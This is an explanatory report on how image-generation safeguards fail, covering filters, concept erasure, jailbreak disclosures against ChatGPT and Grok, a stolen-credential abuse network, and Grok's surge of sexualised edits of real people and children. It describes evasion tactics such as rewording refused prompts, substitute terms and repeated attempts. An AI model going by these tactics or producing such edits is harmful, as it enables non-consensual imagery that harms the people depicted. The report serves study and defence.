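# What online prompt-sharing communities reveal about how image safeguards fail

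## Image safeguards and the communities that discuss them

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers forbid some pictures, such as sexual images of real people who never agreed to them and any sexual image of a child. Many also forbid pornography, gore or extremist propaganda. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a generator from producing or delivering a forbidden picture. People who want such pictures meet online to trade prompts, models and finished images. They do much of this in public, so researchers can count what they ask for and what they get.

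How much a safeguard can do depends first on where the generator runs. A hosted service runs on the provider's computers, so the provider sees each request and can refuse it. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's involvement.

### From prompt to picture

Most open-weight generators are diffusion models or close relatives. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, set out the steps for Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that the company Stability AI first released in August 2022. A text encoder turns the prompt into arrays of numbers that represent its meaning. The model then starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. At every step it estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

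guided estimate = estimate without prompt + η × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A larger η makes the picture match the prompt more closely. At the end, a decoder turns the result into pixels. No step in this process tests whether the picture is acceptable, so a developer who wants such a test has to change the model itself or add a separate check before or after it.

The generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025 works differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes it as autoregressive, meaning it predicts each piece of a picture from the ones before, inside the same model that handles the conversation. Checks can still go in much the same places.

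Editing a photograph by prompt needs only a small change to the set-up. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) trained one network to model p(x | y, c), the probability of a picture x given a context image y and an instruction c. When y is empty, the network generates a picture from the instruction alone. When y is a photograph, the system encodes it in the same form as the picture being generated and places the two side by side, so that the photograph guides every step. The edit preserves faces and poses and takes three to five seconds, and the user can then edit the result again. With such editors, one photograph of a person is enough to make new pictures of them. Previously, users usually needed an adapter (also called a LoRA), a small file that enables a base model to produce a particular style, act or person's likeness.

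### Where a safeguard can act

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague to a hosted service and asks for a sexualised version. The developer put two relevant safeguards in place long before this request, while building the model.

Training-data filtering removes unwanted pictures from the material a model learns from. It works on images and captions, by the million or the billion, and has no information about users. It relies on classifiers, programs that sort pictures into safe and unsafe, and these disagree widely. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four classifiers over the same 7.94 million training images, and the share flagged as unsafe ranged from 1.21% to 12.76%. The paper also trained generators on differently filtered sets. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, about 25% of outputs on 4,000 test prompts were unsafe. Removing every image that one classifier had flagged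 still left about 16% of outputs unsafe.

A model trained on pictures of children and on adult pornography may also combine the two without ever having seen an abuse image, so child-safety organisations recommend removing children from any dataset that holds adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this kind of filtering with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. Models trained on the filtered data still produced the stand-in within 12 prompts, with high probability, and further training on pictures of children removed most of the remaining protection.

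Filtering seems to matter for everyday demand. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found 186 adult-tagged variants of that version on Civitai, a large site for sharing models, compared with 37,075 for version 1. The paper notes that design changes or users' tastes may explain part of the gap.

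Concept erasure alters a finished model so that it can no longer produce a given kind of content. The change is stored in the model's files, so it remains when they are copied or shared. But it covers only the content the developer thought to erase, and it applies to every user alike. Qi and colleagues found that such alterations also degrade some harmless images. Kamachee and colleagues call most current methods brittle because adversarial prompts or a little further training can partly undo them. However, one recent method they cite withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images.

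The chat model is the first safeguard to process the colleague's photograph. In ChatGPT, the user talks to a language model, which decides whether to call the image generator and can refuse. It bases this decision on the conversation, before any image has been generated. OpenAI measured the effect of adding these refusals to the later filters. On prompts from hired attackers, they cut the share of forbidden outputs from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the share of permissible requests that the system refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts modelled on real use, they changed both rates little.

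The next safeguard is the prompt filter, which checks the user's text before the generator makes an image. A filter that checks only text would miss many forbidden edits, because an ordinary photograph and a mild-sounding instruction can combine to produce one. OpenAI therefore checks the uploaded picture together with the text. In 2025 it also barred edits to realistic pictures of children, using a classifier that detected 97% of such pictures. One in five of the pictures it flagged were not realistic pictures of children, but OpenAI accepted these errors when it chose to treat doubtful cases as children.

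The output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it, and can block a forbidden picture even if the prompt was innocent. It can detect nudity, but neither it nor any other check in the chain can determine whether the colleague agreed, because consent does not show in text or images.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives figures for a more recent version of the whole chain. Of the prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke forbidden images, 77.0% ended in a safe picture, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. That last figure is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield the forbidden output under a stated judge and attempt limit. Of the sexual prompts, only 10.4% ended in a safe picture and 89.1% in a block, so preventing forbidden pictures depended almost entirely on the checks around the generator. Because OpenAI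 used a fixed set of prompts chosen to be hard, the figures do not measure how often forbidden pictures reach ordinary users.

Account enforcement responds to what a user does over time. OpenAI rejects uploads that match known child abuse images, bans the account and reports it to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It also suspends some accounts that show a pattern of biological misuse. Because matching finds only known images, OpenAI also runs a classifier to detect new ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a further detection tool. How much a ban deters a user depends on how hard it is to get a new account.

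A user who downloads an open-weight model instead of using a hosted service avoids the chat model, the provider's filters and the account checks. The remaining safeguards are any the developer built into the model and the rules of the site that hosts it. On model-sharing hubs such as Civitai, users publish models, adapters, images and the prompts that made them. Moderators can inspect a file's name, description and sample pictures, but they can't see what people make at home. Outside pressure has shaped Civitai's rules. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes how the site banned several kinds of sexual content and made likenesses of real people harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* covers the ban on models of real people that followed in May 2025. 404 Media later reported that users had copied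 thousands of the banned models to another hub, Hugging Face.

### Three ways to fail

An image safeguard can be evaded, removed or absent from the start. Evasion means that a user finds an input, called a jailbreak, that gets past a working safeguard. Removal means that someone who holds the model's files switches off a filter or retrains the model until the erased content returns. A safeguard is absent when the developer never built one against a type of content or set the system to allow it. These cases need different remedies, since a better filter helps against evasion but does nothing about a copy of the model from which the filter is gone.

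Stable Diffusion's first versions show how easily a removed safeguard can be confused with an absent one. Qi and colleagues write that version 1.4 came without any built-in safety measures. Kamachee and colleagues write that the first release included a filter for sexual images, which anyone who downloaded the system could easily disable. These accounts can both be true because the filter was a separate program packaged with the model. Users removed the filter, leaving a model that had learned from poorly filtered web images and had no safeguard of its own.

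Hosted services can also fail because their rules permit the content. According to Kamachee and colleagues, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, deliberately let its video generator make adult content. On the social network X, users can ask Grok in a public reply to alter a photograph. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, estimate that between 2.94% and 3.05% of some 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok made an image produced a sexualised picture of a real person. An outsider reading such a thread sees the request and the picture but usually cannot tell whether a filter missed the request or the rules allowed it. An earlier audit of 43 incidents, which the paper cites, found that some users evaded the safeguards by using substitute terms.

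In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a forum board where users request sexual fakes of real people. Based on a commercial detector's estimates, Stable Diffusion models produced over 42% of the images, and Wan, an open-weight family from Alibaba, produced about two thirds of the videos. Users who run a model on their own computer don't have to get around a provider's filter.

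### What each community leaves on record

Prompt galleries are websites where people post pictures along with the prompts behind them. They preserve the exact wording and result, but only for attempts that someone thought worth showing. Researchers sometimes build test sets from them. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) covers eight sets with 119,561 prompts in total. About 6,600 of these came from prompt websites and 4,500 from other real-world sources. Software wrote roughly 85%, either by captioning explicit images or by generating sentences around a list of unsafe concepts.

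Model-sharing hubs keep files, tags, descriptions and sample images, so it is fairly easy to count what is available, but no public record shows what people do with a file after they download it. On jailbreak forums, users share inputs that they say got past a safeguard. They seldom report how many attempts failed, and a provider's next update can make the posts obsolete.

A request board is a forum where some users ask for images and others make them, so requests and the resulting images appear in the same thread. Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 threads containing 80,366 posts from 41 days in early 2026 and identified 24,105 sexual fakes in them. Posts on such boards can rarely be linked to a particular user. For *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) gathered 282,154 comments from an anonymous forum, and only 12,069 of them, about 4%, carried a username. They also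 collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities. These have account names, but much of the material advertises commercial "nudify" apps, so it is more informative about sellers than about makers.

Private chat groups on services such as Telegram, Discord and Session are the least documented, and researchers mostly know of them from links that people post elsewhere. For their study of video models, Kamachee and colleagues looked through more than 50 websites, apps, Discord servers and Telegram groups. They could not count anything on most of them, so they ended up using six Reddit communities, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's content. Any tally from public forums therefore leaves out an unknown amount of private exchange.

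Grok's threads on X do not belong to a single community, but they form an unusually full record because images are requested, edited and published in the same public place. However, Fontana and colleagues could no longer retrieve the images for 1,436 of the 51,477 conversations they had selected, probably because users or X had deleted them.

### What the studies count

Lawful adult content means sexual images of fictional or consenting adults. Many services forbid it, and a test that counts any nudity as a failure will include it. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. Studies define its scope differently. Cui and colleagues count only explicit images. Fontana and colleagues also count suggestive edits. Of the cases they found, 42.2% involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, 54.1% involved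 a sexualised outfit, and 5.2% involved a change into swimwear, with many cases in more than one category. Their 3% would be lower under the narrower definition. Kamachee and colleagues count adult-tagged models and videos of every kind and assume that these indicate which models people use for NCII. That assumption is reasonable for ranking models, but the counts don't measure how much NCII exists.

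Creţu and colleagues quote the US definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. The law on drawings and other fictional depictions varies between countries. Researchers have legal and ethical reasons not to generate CSAM, so they use stand-ins for it in their measurements.

Context matters most when judging hateful and violent images. OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction and art, and hate symbols in critical or educational settings, so the same picture may break the rules in one conversation and not in another. Academic tests often group these images with sexual ones. Qi and colleagues list seven unsafe categories, including pornography, self-harm and illegal activities. Bavalatti and colleagues found labels so inconsistent across datasets that they discarded them and relabelled every prompt.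 Recent counts of what communities make and share deal almost entirely with sexual images, so evidence on hateful and violent ones comes mainly from test sets and companies' own figures.

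## Where prompt filters and output filters fail on hosted services

The oldest public record of what people asked image generators to draw dates from the early days of Stable Diffusion, and researchers still use test sets made from parts of it. The best known is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts". Patrick Schramowski and colleagues assembled it from more than 4,700 prompts by real users. Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, say the prompts came from the first Stable Diffusion server on the chat platform Discord, which had no prompt filter. Users there had no reason to disguise their requests. I2P covers seven categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and illegal activity. Each prompt comes with an estimate of how likely it is to produce an inappropriate picture, based on two classifiers' judgments of images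 from Stable Diffusion.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other prompt sets, which Yiting Qu and colleagues built for their 2023 paper *Unsafe Diffusion*. One comes from Lexica, a gallery of millions of Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts. Qu's team searched it for 66 keywords, taken from sources such as the content policy of OpenAI's DALL·E generator and lists kept by anti-hate organisations, and kept 404 distinct prompts. The other consists of 500 sentences from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and abusive posts, none of which were written as prompts. From posts that Google's toxicity scorer had flagged, the team kept sentences built like picture captions, then selected the 500 that best matched the pictures a generator made from them. The 4chan set therefore tests how a generator responds to abusive language, but doesn't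 show what forum users ask generators to draw.

These sets also differ from the prompts a filter on a large service has to process. Bavalatti and colleagues found that only 1.6% of the prompts in the eight test sets they reviewed, including I2P, were not in English. Most prompts were short, with lengths clustering around 12 and 45 words. Their tone was more often positive than negative, so a filter that looks for hostile language would miss many of them.

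### What a word list catches

The simplest prompt filter is a list of banned words. Brack and colleagues checked I2P against about 800 words that a third-party website listed as banned on Midjourney, a hosted image service. The list would have blocked 34% of the prompts.

This figure may be low because the list was poor. It included some words but not closely related ones, and it left out several violent subjects. Sexual terms dominated the list, so it blocked sexual prompts at almost four times the rate of hateful ones. Simple misspellings could get past it. Brack and colleagues conclude that a complete list is practically impossible to write and that a list can at best be the first step in a larger system.

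The other explanation is that many of the prompts are harmless as text. In most of the sets that Bavalatti and colleagues relabelled, more than 45% of the prompts did not explicitly ask for a harmful picture. Even if a filter classifies such a prompt correctly, the generator can produce a forbidden image by adding content that the prompt did not mention. Brack and colleagues found this most often with depictions of women. Some innocuous descriptions reliably produced nudity, which they attribute to a close association the model had learned.

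About 1,600 of I2P's 4,700 prompts contained a banned word. By I2P's own estimates, about 1,100 of the other 3,100 had at least an even chance of producing an inappropriate picture. The remaining 2,000 or so were less risky, and a service could reasonably allow many of them. A longer list would catch only part of the 1,100, since some of those prompts also look harmless as text. The estimates come from an early version of Stable Diffusion and use a broad definition of "inappropriate" that includes disturbing art, so they do not measure how many forbidden pictures Midjourney would have made. Even in 2023, a hosted service could also use safeguards other than a word list.

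### Generators that understand indirect requests

The limitations of image generators at the time unintentionally made word lists more effective. A diffusion model that responds mainly to keywords often makes a poor picture when the user avoids a blocked word by describing something indirectly. Leng and colleagues tested whether this is also true of multimodal language models, which process text and images in one system, as the generator in ChatGPT does.

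The researchers compared five such models (Bagel from ByteDance, Janus and Janus Pro from DeepSeek, TokenFlow, and VILA-U) with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. All seven are open-weight, and the researchers switched off any external safeguards, so the main results describe the generators alone. The test used 1,184 prompts: the 404 from Lexica, the 500 from 4chan, 220 from I2P, 30 that Qu's team had made by inserting unsafe phrases into a fixed sentence, and 30 longer rewrites of those. Each model made ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 82,880. OpenAI's moderation classifier then labelled each picture safe or unsafe. On a sample of 400 pictures, it agreed with human judges 89.2% of the time.

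On the longer rewrites, the two diffusion models produced unsafe pictures 28.0% and 20.0% of the time, while the multimodal models ranged from 30.0% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus Pro. Leng and colleagues report that the diffusion models also had lower rates on the other four sets.

They then added an output filter, which makes the test more like a hosted service. The table gives the average share of pictures that passed this filter but that OpenAI's classifier judged unsafe. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

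| Prompt set | Two diffusion models | Five multimodal models |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 2.0–2.9% | 5.1–17.3% |
| Lexica | 3.4–7.3% | 8.0–19.1% |
| 4chan | 1.4–2.7% | 10.0–36.9% |
| Fixed sentence | 20.3–27.7% | 26.7–55.3% |
| Longer rewrites | 15.0–19.0% | 30.0–46.0% |

The filter's effect varied widely between models. On the longer rewrites, it cut Janus Pro's rate from 61.3% to 44.3% but left TokenFlow's at 30.0%. TokenFlow cannot draw explicit sexual images, so its unsafe images were presumably of other kinds, which a detector built mainly for nudity would miss. A better output filter would lower these rates, but the result suggests that providers should not rely on one detector to catch all forbidden content.

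Leng and colleagues tested two explanations for the gap between the two types of model. The first was that a multimodal model expands a vague prompt into a more toxic one before drawing it. They rejected this explanation because the average toxicity score fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247 when they asked three of the models to rephrase the longer prompts.

Their second explanation was that diffusion models often fail to understand the prompt. To test this, they wrote harmless versions of 50 prompts from the 4chan set, keeping the same structure. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures, such as meaningless shapes or garbled lettering, for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones. For the Turbo version, the figures were 66.0% and 66.5%. No multimodal model exceeded 5.5% on either set. Because the damage was about as common with harmless wording, the unsafe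 words could not have been its main cause. The moderation classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, which lowered the diffusion models' scores.

A Chinese translation of the longer rewrites gave a similar result. Neither diffusion model made unsafe pictures, because their output was damaged or unrelated to the text. Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U still made unsafe pictures 18.3%, 19.7% and 24.3% of the time. A service that moves to a multimodal generator therefore needs filters that cover every language and style of phrasing the generator can handle. Test sets that are almost entirely in English will not show whether its filters do this.

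The difference between the two types of model is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. With a second classifier as judge, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored higher than Janus on both the fixed-sentence prompts (41.0% to 39.0%) and the longer rewrites (38.3% to 31.3%). That classifier agreed with people only 73.5% of the time, so its scores deserve less weight, but they show that the ranking of individual models depends on the judge. The study also did not separate the effect of understanding from the effect of the models' different training data. The experiment on damaged pictures is stronger evidence than the overall ranking because it compares each model with itself.

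An appendix to the study includes one hosted service, OpenAI's older DALL·E 2, which rejects many requests before it makes an image. On the fixed-sentence prompts, which name unsafe content openly, the second classifier flagged 4.3% of its results as unsafe, compared with 49.0% for FLUX.1-schnell, an open-weight diffusion model. On I2P the two were almost equal, at 6.3% for DALL·E 2 and 6.1% for FLUX.1-schnell. This is weak evidence that prompt filters stop explicit requests well but have little effect when the wording is mild, because the generators themselves differ and the classifier's false alarms could account for much of a 6% rate.

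### Harm outside the words and the pixels

Filters with better language understanding would close some of these gaps, but not those where the harm depends on facts that appear in neither the prompt nor the image.

Among the 1,100 risky I2P prompts that passed the word list, Brack and colleagues found more than 100 about public figures, 80 of them about Donald Trump. Most of the resulting pictures showed the person in a situation that could damage their reputation, such as prison. The prompt contains a name and an everyday scene, and the picture shows a clothed adult. A satirist might publish it as an obvious joke, while someone else might post it as a news photograph. Neither filter can distinguish these users, because they differ in what they do with the picture afterwards.

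Sexual images of real people raise the same problem in a more serious form, since neither check can detect whether the person consented. An edit that puts a colleague in a bikini, like many that Grok users requested, can also humiliate that person without containing any nudity for a detector to find.

Providers often can't tell whether the person pictured has consented, so they base their rules on something a filter can detect. They may refuse all sexual images of recognisable people, for example, or reject prompts that ask for celebrities, as Microsoft does to protect against deepfakes. A computer can apply these rules without knowing about consent, but they also block some legitimate requests, and a rule about famous names doesn't protect private people. Users can also look for ways to get the same picture without including what the filter checks for.

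### Repairs and new ways round

The provider of a hosted service can fix a weakness for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. But the hosted provider first has to learn of the weakness, which may happen only after pictures made by exploiting it have spread.

This happened in January 2024, when sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift circulated on X and drew tens of millions of views. 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group whose members used Designer, a free image tool from Microsoft, and reworded requests that it refused. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, traced them to an anonymous forum where users treated defeating such tools' safeguards as a game. Microsoft changed Designer within days, but copies of the pictures were already online. That July, its investigators were again dealing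 with efforts to make sexual pictures of celebrities with Microsoft's services.

The findings on ChatGPT in 2026 came from people looking for weaknesses to report. They worked for Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems. In the first case in its *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company's researchers found a way on 1 January to make sexualised pictures of both invented and real people. They told OpenAI on 28 January and published the finding on 19 February.

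The company reported a second weakness in May, and the BBC covered it in June. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), which relays the BBC's story, describes pictures of gore, sexual violence and people in captivity. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said the researchers had not specifically asked for such material. In that case, a prompt filter had little to detect, and blocking the pictures depended largely on checking them after they were generated. The security company Malwarebytes points out that OpenAI's documentation describes checks at both stages and that neither stopped the images.

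Malwarebytes writes that OpenAI had apparently not replied to Mindgard's report by the time the findings appeared. After the BBC asked about them, OpenAI said it had added safeguards to block such requests. Mindgard's researchers answered that small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures, and that they could still make nude fakes of real people, a problem OpenAI had described as solved.

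Mindgard has a commercial interest in showing that AI systems need testing, and these accounts do not report how many of its attempts failed. OpenAI's decision to add safeguards supports the claim that the original weakness was real. The only evidence that new variants worked afterwards is Mindgard's own account, but the claim is plausible because TechCentral.ie notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had found jailbreaks in every system it tested. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, October 2026) described an attack by security researchers that reportedly worked fairly consistently on newer image generators from both companies.

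If a provider repairs a filter by blocking only the reported prompt and close copies of it, other prompts with the same effect still work. If it blocks everything that resembles the prompt, it refuses ordinary requests more often. When OpenAI added refusals to its chat model, it accepted that the model would refuse some ordinary requests too.

Repeated attempts make the problem harder. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported Mindgard's claim that the same jailbreak also worked on Grok. The news site's own attempts ended in refusals, and Mindgard replied that repetition could eventually produce a forbidden picture. Both statements can be true, because image generation involves chance. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

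1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. A journalist who tries it a few times will probably see only refusals, but a user who keeps trying will probably get the image. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a provider may notice the repeated requests and suspend the account. Limits on accounts therefore matter even when the filters stop almost every request.

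### Access through stolen accounts

Account limits depend on requests coming from the customer who holds the account. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the company's case against a group it calls Storm-2139, whose members collected login credentials that customers had left exposed on public sites. They used the credentials to enter accounts with several generative AI services, including the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. They then altered what the services could do and resold the access, with instructions for making prohibited images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

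Some members of the group wrote the software, and others adapted it and supplied it to customers, often with several levels of service and payment. The customers could then make the pictures without knowing how to break into an account or write the tools. In a later account of the investigation, Microsoft says that six people built the tools and ten others used them to make images. It alleges that the network produced thousands of abusive pictures of celebrities, women and people of colour, many of them sexually explicit, violent or hateful. The software included a relay that concealed the activity and stored the images on a computer in Virginia.

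Users with stolen access still had to get past the filters. According to Microsoft's investigators, they retried blocked prompts in altered forms, exchanged methods that worked, and entered thousands of prompts meant to defeat the safeguards. The theft gave them more room to experiment, because if the provider closes an account after repeated violations, the rightful customer loses access and the intruder moves on to another stolen credential. Microsoft saw this pattern at the start, when its staff revoked one stolen code in July 2024 and more then appeared on an anonymous message board.

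Microsoft's response went beyond better filters. Masada writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the company revoked the group's access, added safeguards against the activity it had observed, and helped affected customers secure their credentials. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a US federal court and obtained an order that let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft also marks images from its generators with information about their origin, which investigators used to identify many of the pictures involved.

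Microsoft presents the members' reaction as evidence that the lawsuit deterred them. After the court unsealed the case, some members blamed one another in messages to the company's lawyers, while others published the lawyers' personal details. These messages show that the lawsuit disrupted the group, but Microsoft gives no figures on whether abuse of its image services fell afterwards. Its description of the network also consists largely of allegations in a civil complaint. The theft shows more clearly that an outsider can use a customer's exposed credential to reach a generator the provider would never have sold them, and that no check on prompts or pictures can detect that the account belongs to someone else.

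## Editing photographs of real people

When a user uploads a photograph of someone, the provider doesn't learn who that person is or whether they agreed to the edit. A stolen credential similarly hides who is using the service.

A request made only in words has to identify its target, usually by name, and a filter can look for names. Uploading a photograph makes the name unnecessary. Digital Camera World's *Google's AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* describes a 2025 test in which Google's chatbot Gemini refused to make a fake picture of a politician from a written request, but made one once the tester supplied a photograph. That gap was open only briefly. A provider can also compare uploads with a list of famous faces, but most targets would not be on it. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics, a European organisation that investigates online platforms,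 Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 pictures made by Grok and recognised public figures in only 6%. The recognition tool probably missed minor celebrities, but the great majority of the people pictured seem to have been ordinary users.

Identifying the person in a photograph would not show whether they consented to the edit. Someone who wants to see how a swimsuit would look on them and someone who wants to humiliate a colleague can send the same kind of photograph with the same instruction. The harm also depends on who is pictured. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. To anyone who doesn't know her, the result may look like an ordinary portrait.

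A provider can ask users to declare that they have permission, but an abuser can lie. Sometimes the provider has better information. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of mentions of Grok on X were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions as well as image requests, so they don't measure abuse. But they show that X usually knew the person asking was not the person who had posted.

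X could therefore have allowed only the account that posted a photograph to ask Grok to edit it. This rule would have blocked some harmless jokes and repairs to old family pictures, and users could have got round it by saving a photograph and uploading it again. But it would have stopped a pattern that Bouchaud documents, in which teenagers posted pictures of themselves with an innocent request to Grok and strangers replied asking for sexualised or degrading versions.

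### Revealing edits with Gemini and ChatGPT

In December 2025 WIRED reported that people were using Gemini and ChatGPT to alter photographs of clothed women to show them in bikinis. According to Mwende's summary of the report, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025), users in one Reddit thread exchanged prompts and techniques for getting Gemini to change the clothes in a photograph. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, which another user supplied. When WIRED alerted Reddit, its safety team removed the request and the picture. Reddit also banned the forum, which Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) identifies as a community for jailbreaking ChatGPT. The same newsletter notes that Google and OpenAI had recently released image models that made such edits more realistic.

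In what Mwende calls limited tests, WIRED also tried the chatbots itself and found that basic requests in English were enough to turn photographs of fully clothed women into bikini pictures. The account doesn't include the number of attempts or failures, so the success rate is unknown.

Google answered that its policies prohibit making sexually explicit content with its tools. A picture of a woman in a bikini is not usually explicit, so that rule may not cover the edit. OpenAI's policy fits the case much better because it forbids altering another person's likeness without consent, and OpenAI said it bans accounts that make explicit deepfakes. But it also said it had loosened some guardrails earlier that year for adult bodies in non-sexual situations. OpenAI had therefore relaxed a limit that a filter can check and was relying more on its consent rule.

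### What Grok allowed

Grok combined an image editor with a social network. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on an investigation under the country's privacy law for businesses, describes how the product developed. Users could reach Grok through a chatbot inside X, a separate app and website, or a public account that they could address in a thread. The public account, whose answers were public by default, began making pictures in March 2025 and editing them about a month later.

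The first warning came in May 2025. Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos* recalls a report from that month that Grok was removing women's clothes in photos on request and posting the results. Grok later began refusing similar requests. xAI therefore knew about this kind of misuse more than half a year before the scandal, and Grok was capable of refusing.

In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that was better at preserving a person's face during an edit. In August it added a mode for adult content, including full nudity, to the Grok website. On 23 and 24 December it put an edit button on pictures throughout X, including those posted by other people. The button took users to the separate Grok website, where they could edit the picture and then download the result or post it on X.

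X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they began investigating sexual images made without consent on 28 December. On the same day, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two young girls. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a later post from the account admitting "lapses in safeguards". Since the account publishes text that the chatbot generates, neither post is good evidence of what the company's staff knew or had decided.

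Use of the tool grew sharply after 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from that date.

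### Estimating the number of sexualised images

Three groups estimated what share of these pictures were sexualised. They studied overlapping periods but counted different things.

| Who counted | Pictures examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
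| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group that studies online abuse, produced the best-known figure, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. It took a random sample, classified the pictures with the help of AI and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the numbers, which rest on an estimated total of 4.6 million images:

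all sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

sexualised images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

If the sample was random, sampling error would change the first estimate by only about 1% in either direction. The second estimate is based on only 101 pictures, so its range is wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in classifying pictures or judging ages could add further error to both estimates.

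The definition behind the Center's figure of 3 million matters more than the sampling. The Center counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The definition did not require the person to be real or to have objected. The 3 million therefore includes some pictures that people made of themselves or of invented characters, and it is not a count of NCII. In a smaller sample of about 500 posts, collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin and reported by the Guardian, nearly three quarters asked for non-consensual edits to the clothing of real women or minors. This gives some idea of how much of the 3 million was NCII, but the share can't be applied directly because it describes requests, not finished pictures.

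The New York Times estimate of 1.8 million is lower partly because it leaves out men. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women. If the same was true of the Center's sample, removing the men would bring its 65% down to about 53%, which would close half of the gap. Much of the rest may come from the newspaper's deliberately cautious method. The newspaper used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, and reporters then checked a selection by hand.

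In AI Forensics' report, Bouchaud found that 2% of all images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure counts people whatever they were wearing, so it is not a rate of sexualised images of children. It also includes people who look 18 and would be adults, though the organisation later described the same group as under 18 in a policy brief. Bouchaud examined these pictures by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. The Center's figure for sexualised images of children is 0.5%, but its sample covers more of the surge and its definition is broader, so the two findings are compatible.

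### Requests that state a lack of consent

Software can't tell from a photograph whether the person consented to an edit, but a user can tell it that they didn't. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports the results of a test of Grok by nine Reuters reporters. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They also gave Grok invented scenarios in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed.

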